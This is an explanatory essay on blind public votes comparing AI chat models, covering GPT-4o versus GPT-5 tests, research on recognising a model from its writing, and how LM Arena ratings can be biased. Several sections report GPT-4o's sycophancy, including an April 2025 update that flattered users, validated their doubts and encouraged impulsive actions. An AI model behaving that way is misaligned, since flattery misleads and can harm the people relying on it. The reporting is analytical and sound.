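Both models had instructions to give short answers without formatting because otherwise, the developer explained, "its too easy to see which one is which". This made the models harder to recognise but also removed some of what people were complaining about. One Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat was upset to get "literally one sentence" where GPT-4.5, an older model, would have written a little paragraph with an exclamation mark. Votes on the site could not test that complaint because both models had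 been told to be brief. David Manley had refused to let Clark equalize his amplifier for much the same reason.

The only published results are those that visitors posted themselves. VentureBeat found that a slight majority of these visitors preferred GPT-5. It reports more than 213,000 views but gives no vote totals. The people who posted may also differ from those who didn't, since a GPT-4o enthusiast who unexpectedly chose GPT-5 might be more likely to post than one who chose GPT-4o. A slight majority in such a sample is very weak evidence about users in general.

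The site was also less informative for individual visitors than it may have seemed. A visitor with no preference had a 2/32 (0.06) chance of giving all five votes to one model or the other, so even a unanimous result missed the usual 0.05 threshold. To reach it, a visitor needed at least 9 votes out of 10 or 15 out of 20 for the same model. Someone who prefers GPT-4o's answers 70 per cent of the time still has a 16 per cent chance of giving most of their five votes to GPT-5. Some of the people who said the test had changed their minds may have chosen the shortest version and got a misleading result by chance.

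### Surge AI's 850 conversations

Surge AI hired 490 evaluators, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on topics likely to bring out a model's personality, such as venting, casual conversation and sensitive life advice. Surge AI left out science and advanced reasoning. GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 both answered, and Surge AI randomly assigned them the labels "Model A" and "Model B" for each conversation.

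Evaluators applied 13 labels to each model and explained their choices in writing. For ten qualities, including length, emotional intelligence, truthfulness and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), they recorded no issues, minor issues or major issues. The other three labels covered refusals, tone and overall quality. Evaluators then said which answer they preferred and by how much.

Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent, with 9 per cent tied. Surge AI calls this a slight preference at one point and, wrongly, a "clear preference" in its conclusion. The percentages correspond to about 408 votes against 366, and evaluators with no overall preference would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Excluding ties, GPT-4o's share was 52.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 56. Surge AI would have needed about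 2,700 non-tied votes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of that size.

Surge AI paid for the study itself and did not collaborate with any AI lab. It sells human evaluation and training data to such labs, so it has no obvious stake in which model wins, but it benefits if people believe that human evaluators notice things automatic tests miss.

The labels give a clearer result than the vote. Evaluators reported sycophancy in 9 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 2 per cent for GPT-5, or about 76 conversations against 17, which is far too large a difference to be chance. They also criticised GPT-5 more often for sounding robotic, though they made this complaint about both models more than half the time. GPT-4o wrote casually and used emojis, while GPT-5 was politer and more detached. But some evaluators felt that GPT-4o was "just trying to get me to go away", and GPT-5 more often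 followed up by offering further help.

People disagreed about whether some of these traits were good. One evaluator, who had asked about a lack of success in dating, disliked GPT-4o's assurance that they were "worthy of love, just as you are" and preferred GPT-5's suggestion to ask trusted friends for feedback. Another felt that GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability in a prompt, while GPT-5 had offered only useful advice. These disagreements may explain why the vote was so close. Surge AI did not report how strongly each label was associated with the preference, so its explanation of the vote rests mainly on evaluators' comments and selected examples.

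GPT-4o's small lead in Surge AI's test is compatible with GPT-5's small lead on the voting site. Surge AI kept the formatting and asked about personal matters, whereas the site removed the formatting and included technical problems. Either lead could also be due to chance or to who took part.

### Telling the models apart, and recognising them

People gave a preference in both votes, so neither vote measured whether they could tell the two models apart. Evaluators called only 9 per cent of the comparisons a tie, but that doesn't show they could tell the models apart. A model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a person can prefer one of two answers from a single model. An amplifier test doesn't have this problem, because the same recording through the same amplifier sounds the same twice. A tester could include pairs in which both answers are from GPT-4o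 to find out how many preferences come from this variation.

The sycophancy labels are better evidence of a noticeable difference, because evaluators applied them far more often to one hidden model than to the other. They don't show how reliably any one person could tell which model wrote a given answer.

The voters may also not all have been blind. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that the company increased GPT-4o's use of emojis in January 2025 and reduced it slightly in March. Surge AI left emojis and bulleted lists in the answers, and found that GPT-5 very often ended with an offer beginning "If you like, I can". Long-time daily users of ChatGPT could have recognised GPT-4o's style, and others could have learned what to look for from news of the backlash. Surge AI does not report asking its evaluators to guess which model wrote each answer.

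The voting site's instruction to both models probably made them harder to recognise, but word choice and tone could still have revealed them. Some visitors came to the site because they missed GPT-4o, and they were the most likely to recognise it and had the most reason to vote for it. Others wanted to show that the complaints were foolish. Without a record of which model voters thought wrote each response, we can't estimate how much recognition affected the result or tell which model it favoured.

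### Whether longer use would change the verdict

OpenAI had already found that short-term approval can be misleading. In April 2025 it tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become so sycophantic that it validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the company should have paid more attention to the testers. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

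That experience suggests that a quick vote may favour a flattering model, which would help GPT-4o. Longer use could also count against GPT-5, because an offer of further help that seems considerate once may become irritating at the end of every answer. Neither blind vote can show which effect is larger. A better method might adapt the idea of the hour meters that Yaniger attached to his two preamplifiers. Software could pick one of the models at random each day for several months and record how much people used it. People might still recognise the models, but the test would measure their long-term behaviour.

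In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 scripted emotional conversations, running each conversation five times per model. Each conversation had ten turns, which is longer than a single answer but far short of months of use. An AI system scored all 2,100 responses. Average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, differences small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115). Keeman and Keeman concluded that empathy had not changed.

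The evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the one that prompted the complaints, and every model had instructions to "be warm", which could hide a difference in how warm they are by default. All three models also had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for one to do better. The scoring did show that GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis and worse at avoiding risky advice, but that doesn't show it could detect the loss of warmth that users complained about.

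### Different prompts and different standards

Users often judge models by trying them on their own tasks, a practice called vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical users, and found that 82 per cent had done this. They also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They found that people differ both in what they ask a model to do and in how they judge the answer. For example, one person may want a patient explanation of some code, while another wants only the code.

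Itzhak and colleagues invented four users and had AI judges compare models from each user's point of view. One comparison was between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5, on 100 programming problems. The judges first compared answers to the original prompts, then answers to prompts rewritten to suit each user. If only one model's code worked, that model won. Otherwise the result depended on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what the user cared about.

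| Invented user | GPT-5.1's wins, original prompts | GPT-5.1's wins, personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 82% |

The original prompts were the same for all four users, so the large differences in the first column come from how the judges weighed the answers. That column averages 44 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for GPT-4o, but none of the four users had one. The beginner's result reversed when the prompts changed. Neutral rewording had little effect, so the reversal came from what the new prompts asked for.

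The experiment used AI judges, invented users and programming tasks, so the percentages are little evidence about people who missed GPT-4o's company. The first column is more reliable than the second, because in a small check human judges mostly agreed with the AI judges on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the personalised ones. Still, the experiment shows how an average can hide strong preferences. If one user in five preferred GPT-4o's answers 90 per cent of the time and everyone else preferred them 40 per cent of the time, a blind vote would split evenly.

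An even vote would count against the claim that GPT-5 is worse for most people, at least on the prompts in the test. Someone who says GPT-4o was better for writing stories could still be right, and could test this by having a friend run 20 of their own prompts through both models, remove the names and shuffle each pair. Choosing GPT-4o in at least 15 of the 20 pairs would be good evidence of a consistent preference, though someone who had used the model for a year might choose it because they recognised it. The test was still possible in October 2026, when *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest version of GPT-4o from developers but still offered others.

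## How accurately a model can be recognised from its writing

Neither of the blind votes on GPT-4o and GPT-5 shows how often voters recognised a model. Researchers have measured how accurately a model can be identified from its text, but they have mostly tested computer programs rather than human readers. The programs are very accurate when the models come from different large companies, and less accurate when the models are closely related.

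### Classifiers trained on thousands of answers

For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 answers per model to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to identify which model wrote a text, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

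Models from one family are harder to tell apart because they share much of their training. When the classifier chose between four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it was right 59.8 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When it chose between only two sizes, it was right 63 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

Sun and colleagues also tried to separate answers from a single model, generated with different settings for how it picks each word. Accuracy was only slightly above chance. This control shows that the classifier doesn't find a convincing difference between just any two batches of text.

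Both models on the GPT-4o voting site were instructed to give short answers without formatting. Sun and colleagues tested the two parts of that instruction separately on four smaller models: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. With neither part, the classifier named the right model 96.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 93.0 per cent when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4 per cent when they had to use plain text, which more than doubled the errors. Both instructions together, as on the voting site, might have had a larger effect.

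Much of the remaining difference between models is vocabulary. When the researchers stripped the punctuation and formatting from the five chat models' answers and shuffled the words, the classifier still got 88.9 per cent right. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly!", for example, and Claude with "According to the text". The first word or fragment of an answer alone gave about 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when another model rephrased or translated the answers, so the models' answers also differ in content.

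Some differences between models are easy to describe, and a voter could notice them without studying 50,000 labelled answers. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for traits on which two models differ, describes them, and has a panel of AI judges score answers for each trait. Applied to real users' conversations with Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, the system described Llama as friendly, funny and somewhat controversial. Traits of this kind predicted with 80 per cent accuracy which model had written an answer, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They predicted which answer people preferred with only 61 per cent accuracy. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because people disagree about which answer is better, whereas each answer has only one author.

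A person could learn such traits from a short description, but might score them less consistently than the AI judges used here. The 80 per cent figure comes from only one pair of models.

Accuracy on one comparison understates the risk when a model keeps the same label for several. Suppose a reader is right 80 per cent of the time on each comparison, independently, and sees five comparisons in which model A is always the same model. If the reader goes with the majority of the five impressions, the probability of naming A correctly is

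$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k}=0.94.$$

Surge AI limited this problem by assigning the labels afresh for each conversation, though a conversation can itself contain several answers from each model.

### Asking a frontier model who wrote a text

A classifier has to learn from examples of the models it will have to recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether leading models can recognise a text's author without such training. They had 34 models from 11 laboratories write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, using 25 prompts for each genre. Each news prompt gave the topic and length of a real article from October 2026, and the model wrote its own version. The models refused a few prompts, leaving 2,542 texts.

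Five models then read the texts one at a time, without web access. The prompt was "zero-shot" (it contained no worked examples) and didn't list possible authors. Each model was asked to identify the developer, model family and exact version behind each text, and to give quoted evidence, reasoning and a level of confidence.

| Model reading the texts | Right laboratory, all texts | Texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
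|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Other researchers have found that AI models increasingly write alike, which makes the top three models' scores more striking. Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But DeepSeek's model was right less often than the roughly 15 per cent it would have scored by answering "Google" every time.

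The 98 per cent figure applies only to texts that came from one of the three big laboratories. Fable 5.2 recognised nearly all of the 299 Claude texts, but it was right only 51 per cent of the time when it answered "Anthropic", because it also gave that answer for nearly 300 texts from other laboratories. When it answered "OpenAI", it was right 39 per cent of the time. This problem matters to someone who finds an unsigned text and is told that Claude wrote it, but not to someone who already knows that the candidates are Claude and GPT.

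Most of the confusion follows a pattern. The three best readers named Claude as the source of at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

Desai and colleagues suggest that this is due to distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of another laboratory's model and the new model picks up the other's style. Anthropic has reported that Moonshot and Zhipu distilled Claude. But a reader unfamiliar with a new model may also simply guess a famous one. This seems to have happened with Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model. Opus 5.5 attributed 88 per cent of Kimi K2's texts to Claude but cited few of Claude's usual traits.

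There is good evidence that Kimi K3 writes like Claude, though the evidence of how it came to do so is less direct. All three readers noticed the same dry wit in its texts as in Claude's, and a separate statistical analysis also found that its style had shifted towards Claude's. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot as the developer for 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi K2.5, but it did so for none of K3's. Even a wrong guess like this can undo the blinding in a comparison, because a reader who mistakes K3 for Claude could rate it higher or lower for that reason.

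Identifying the laboratory doesn't help to distinguish two of its models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the readers were poor at naming the exact model. Opus 5.5 named it for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of those by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 named it for one of the 1,792 texts by those newer models. Both readers usually named an older model from the right laboratory, probably because they hadn't come across the newer versions in training. Choosing between two known versions is easier, so these low scores don't show that the versions write alike.

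### The clues in the text

In their explanations, readers largely agree on how models from the three big laboratories write. They associate GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with charity towards opposing views and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. They also say that GPT leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

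In one case Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story about two brothers adrift in the Gulf to Gemini 3 Flash. It wrote that the story's stylistic habits could fit several models, but that "the formatting artifacts are much more specific to Gemini", meaning the mixed apostrophes and stray spaces. These artifacts are like the relay clunk that let Meyer identify an amplifier with no music playing. They have nothing to do with the quality of the writing, and a tester could remove them automatically. Hedging and dry wit, by contrast, are part of what a reader is supposed to judge.

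These explanations are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because a model's stated reasons for an answer may not be what produced it. The texts were also longer than most chatbot answers. In each genre at least three quarters of them had more than 600 words, and the median story had about 2,000. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the same models would recognise the one-sentence answers that annoyed a visitor to the GPT-4o voting site.

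### Two answers to the same prompt

Voters usually see two answers side by side, and *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested recognition in that format. Each test paired an answer from a target model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4) with another model's answer to the same prompt. A program had to pick out the target model's answer, and guessing would be right half the time.

The table compares four of their methods. The first uses only the number of words in each answer. The second counts how often each word and two-word phrase appears. The AI judge is Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model from Google, which was given a few labelled examples first. The trained detector is a language model the researchers trained separately for each target. The prompts came from users of a public leaderboard.

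| Target and alternative | Length alone | Word counts | AI judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and 11 other models | 56% | 71% | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 others | 79% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 others | 64% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 52% | 69% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 59% | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 64% | 86% | 92% |

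GPT-4o was the hardest of the three targets to recognise with all of these methods. Length is a strong clue to Gemini 2.5 Pro in general, but it is little or no help in telling apart models from the same family. Word counts are also much less useful for that task. The judge and the detector lose less accuracy, which suggests that related models differ in ways that simple counts don't capture.

The untrained judge beats the detector only in the row for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The judge may have been partly choosing the better answer instead of recognising GPT-4o's style. In Cho and Kim's full results for GPT-4o, the judge was right about 92 per cent of the time against two small three-billion-parameter models, but only 71 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that picked the stronger answer would show much the same pattern.

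The detector's 74 per cent also needs some caution. The entry for GPT-4o against an unrelated small Qwen model has the same figure and the same value on a second measure of accuracy, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini do seem hard to separate, since another trained classifier, which chose among all the models, managed only 59 per cent on them.

On a second set of prompts, the standard Alpaca instructions, the judge's average fell to between 62 and 68 per cent for the three targets, while the detector's stayed between 89 and 98 per cent. How well an untrained judge recognises a model evidently depends heavily on the prompts. The same may be true of people. A voter who recognises GPT-4o when it gives advice about a break-up might not recognise it in a recipe.

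### What people can recognise

The most specific result for a human comes from the creator of *Blind Tests*, an online music quiz, who reported getting 13 out of 14 right when telling Claude Opus 4.5's music from that of its successor, Opus 4.6. Each model started with a short piece of music written as computer code and a request to develop it and add some of its own personality. It then reworked its own output many times. The quiz first plays labelled examples by both models, then presents two unlabelled pieces and asks which one is by Opus 4.5.

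The probability of doing this well by guessing is 0.0009. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the creator's long-run accuracy is 66 to nearly 100 per cent. Luck is a poor explanation, and the result shows that at least one person could tell two successive versions of a model apart by their output.

The creator's result proves little about anyone else. The creator had designed the experiment and spent far longer with this music than an ordinary listener would. They may also have heard some of the test pieces before and could have answered from memory. The quiz includes a question about prior exposure to the samples, presumably for this reason. People who score 13 out of 14 are also more likely to publish the result than people who score 8. The scores of everyone who took the quiz without having heard the pieces would give a fairer estimate, but the page does not display them.

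A second quiz used music written in code by four models from different companies. The creator got 12 out of 16, and random guessing would do at least that well about once in 26,000 attempts. All four mistakes involved one model that the creator had not listened to much, which suggests that familiarity matters. The creator had also noticed that GPT-5.2 used features of the music software that some of the others never used, a mechanical clue like Gemini's apostrophes. Models may be easier or harder to recognise from music written in code than from prose.

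Some controlled studies have tested a different skill, telling AI writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably distinguish articles by people from articles by six AI models. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), a study of the upper limit of human ability, reports that 19 annotators were right 87.6 per cent of the time across 16 collections of text in nine languages.

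Participants in the first study averaged about two judgements each, so the results reflect casual readers, and a few skilled readers could easily have gone unnoticed. The two studies also used different texts, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the readers. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy was higher among people who rated their own knowledge of the subject more highly, and that it dropped after about 30 texts in a row. Both findings would matter in a test of model recognition, where a tired voter may stop noticing clues.

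Neither study shows how well people can name the model that wrote a text. A reader may detect AI writing from the stated morals and careful hedging that many models share, without knowing which model produced it. Another reader may be unable to tell GPT-4o's best work from a journalist's but easily tell it from Claude's, if only one of the two models uses emojis.

Testing readers directly would be fairly easy. They would study labelled answers from two models, then read answers to new prompts, one at a time and in random order, and name the model each time. Sixteen answers per reader would be enough to detect most readers who are right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the readers could be people who have used one of the models daily for months, and the other half people who have never used either. Comparing the two groups' scores would show whether blinding works least well for the users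 most attached to a model.

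## Anonymous voting on LM Arena when voters recognise the model

The largest blind comparison of AI models is a website where anyone can vote. It began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. With so many votes, luck has little effect on the scores, but more votes don't remove any bias that comes from voters recognising the models.

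### How the site collects votes

The site picks two models to answer a visitor's prompt and labels them only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, list four possible votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the rankings only if the visitor cast it while the names were hidden. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but those votes don't count.

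The easiest way to defeat the blind is to ask the models who they are. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter, strengthened in July 2025, that uses an AI classifier to detect prompts such as "What is your name?" and discards the conversations that contain them. These conversations account for less than 4 per cent of votes. The changelog describes checks only on users' prompts, so the filter may miss a model that names itself unprompted. Arena also limits repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10 per cent of votes. Since September 2025 it has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

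None of these filters can catch a visitor who recognises a model by its style without saying so. The site helps people learn these styles by showing the models' names after every vote.

### How votes become ratings

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives each model a single score *R*. On the usual scale, the probability that A beats B is

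$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 400 to winning ten out of eleven. Arena finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, giving less weight to match-ups that appear often. It can therefore compare models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76 per cent of the time.

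That prediction depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's strength against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the assumption on Arena's votes and found that it fails for similar models.

The leading models' scores are so close that a small bias can move a model many places. On 23 November 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese outlet IT之家, listed the top model at 1527 points, the second at 1520, the seventh at 1503 and the 29th at 1482. By the rating formula, the top model would beat the 29th in only 56 per cent of votes.

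Arena publishes a margin of error with each score. In early September, IT之家 reported a margin of ±5 points for the leader, based on 27,189 votes, and ±4 for the runner-up, based on 72,099. These margins cover only random variation in which votes came in, so they would be just as narrow if many voters had known which model they were voting for.

### What recognition does to a rating

Suppose that a share *r* of voters recognise model A, and that a share *b* of those vote for it by name, whatever it wrote. Votes by name are then a share *rb* of the total. The other voters judge the answers, and A wins a share *q* of their votes. A's observed share is

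$$q(1-rb)+rb.$$

Suppose model A is slightly worse than its opponent, with *q* = 0.45. If 60 per cent of voters recognise A and 30 per cent of those vote by name, *rb* is 0.18, and A's observed share is 0.45 × 0.82 + 0.18, or 0.549. A's deficit of about 35 rating points becomes a lead of about 34. This 69-point swing is larger than the gap between first and 29th place in November.

Even much less loyalty would affect the scores. Model A would draw level if one vote in eleven were cast for it because of its name. For a model that started level, fewer than 3 such votes in 100 would add 10 points, twice the leader's margin of error in September. Collecting more votes would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

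*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) considers what happens when some users have no incentive to vote carefully and vote at random. Random votes pull every result towards 50 per cent. This narrows the gap between two models but, unlike voting for a model because of its name, can't be expected to put the worse one ahead.

The formula leaves out several things. It ignores ties, and it assumes that people who recognise A would otherwise judge the answers as everyone else does. That is doubtful, since people who have used a model for a year probably like its answers more than average. It also assumes that nobody recognises the opponent or votes against A by name. If a further share *h* of those who recognise A always vote against it, the observed share becomes

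$$q\bigl(1-r(b+h)\bigr)+rb.$$

With *h* = 0.1 and the other values as before, A gets 52.2 per cent and leads by about 15 rating points instead of 34. The effects also largely cancel if the opponent's followers are equally loyal and recognise it equally often. The bias should therefore be greatest when a famous model with a distinctive style is compared with a little-known one.

The effect also depends on the opponent's strength. If 18 per cent of votes are cast by name, a model that would otherwise win 20 per cent of votes against a strong opponent gets 34 per cent, a gain of 129 points. A model that would otherwise win 80 per cent against a weak opponent gets 84 per cent, a gain of only 42 points. The Bradley-Terry model fits one score to both results as closely as possible, so the 69-point swing applies to a single pair and not necessarily to a model's position on the whole board.

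### What is known about recognition and loyalty

There seem to be no measurements of *r* or *b* for human voters, so the values 0.6 and 0.3 are only illustrative. Programs can recognise many models very accurately, but evidence about people is scarce, and *r* must vary greatly between a daily user of ChatGPT and a first-time visitor. Most of the evidence on *b* comes from AI judges that were shown the names, so it doesn't establish how a person who is fond of Claude would vote. Even among AI judges, the effect of names varies. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11 to 51 per cent, whereas *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that names made judges slightly less likely to favour their own answers.

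In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which the user talks to a model chosen by name, into blind comparisons between two random models. It found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Users may have recognised the company's style and voted out of loyalty, but they may also have simply liked the style. A model may also be better at continuing a conversation that another model from the same organisation began. Arena's changelog gives neither the cause nor the size of the advantage.

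Arena now corrects for this bias by adding a term to the regression that calculates the scores. It can do this because it has a record of which company's model the user had been talking to. It has no such record in an ordinary comparison, so it can't tell where a voter's loyalties lie.

Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. They treated the votes as blind, so that "a person cannot judge a model by its reputation". If voters had become better at recognising their favourites, each model's share of the votes should have shifted. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is mild, indirect evidence against a growing bias. The analysis would have missed a constant bias, or shifts that favoured the stronger model in some pairs and the weaker in others.

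Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, an imperfect way to identify a person, and among votes on easy English prompts. Chen and colleagues concluded that people's standards rise as they get used to better models. This is a good reason to distrust complaints based on memory, because a model can seem worse to a user than it did last year when only the user's standards have changed.

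*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founding paper, reports earlier evidence that the votes are sound. Experts who fact-checked the answers in 160 comparisons agreed with the public 72 to 83 per cent of the time, so it is unlikely that most votes were careless. But every comparison set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model, so the agreement is weak evidence that votes are reliable when the leading models are only a few points apart. Although the experts also judged without seeing the models' names, they could have recognised GPT-4-Turbo as easily as the public could.

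Recognition also makes coordinated voting possible, a threat to public leaderboards that *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* examines.

### Liking a style without recognising the model

A voter who doesn't know which model wrote an answer may still prefer it because it is long and neatly formatted. The blinding has worked in this case, and the preference is genuine. It is misleading only if we use the ranking to measure how correct or useful the answers are. An audio tester can match loudness before a test, but Arena can't shorten an answer without changing what it says, so it corrects for style after the votes are cast.

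Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this correction, called style control, in August 2024. They counted four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or fragments of words), and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, they compared the two answers' counts, *s*, by dividing the difference by the sum:

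$$z=\frac{s_A-s_B}{s_A+s_B}.$$

An answer of 520 tokens therefore counts as barely longer than one of 500 (*z* = 0.02), but an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20 (*z* = 0.33). The four values then enter the regression beside the models' strengths, *β*, which are the ratings on another scale:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4.$$

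Here *P* is the probability that A wins, and each *γ* measures how strongly voters reward a feature. If two answers have the same length and formatting, every *z* is zero and *P* depends only on the models' strengths. The adjusted ranking therefore estimates how the models would do if all their answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT model.

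The correction can remove too much. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, and the regression then attributes to length some of what voters liked about the content. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The correction can also remove too little, since none of the four features measures flattery or warmth, which mattered to the people who missed GPT-4o. A correction that works for one use may also not work for another. In August 2025 Arena returned its web search leaderboard to the ordinary formula after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

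Scale AI also corrects for loading time on its rival leaderboard. A slow answer gives voters a clue to the model's identity beyond the text itself, just as the delay when an assistant swaps cables gives listeners a clue in an audio test.

Style control does not correct for voters' loyalty to a model. Someone who recognises Claude and votes for it out of loyalty does so whether its answer is long or short, so the regression counts the vote as evidence of Claude's strength.

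### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the site, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. But Arena's visitors had voted on a different version from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement of 8 April, which Willison reproduces, the platform described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The platform published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to test the public version.

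This could happen without voters recognising the model. They may well have preferred its answers, and the score may have fairly measured how much, but the product they scored was different from the one people could download. Randi had raised a similar worry about Fremer's own cables.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses part of this problem. A company that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it has been retested.

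### Private tests and the best of many scores

The Llama 4 case drew attention to the private testing that preceded it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and publish only the best. In the three months leading up to Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies.

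Choosing the best of many scores overstates a model's strength even if all the versions are equally good, because the luckiest version wins. Singh and colleagues showed how much luck can matter by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling the platform. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

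Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps only its best score is exploiting that noise.

Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gains and reported inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

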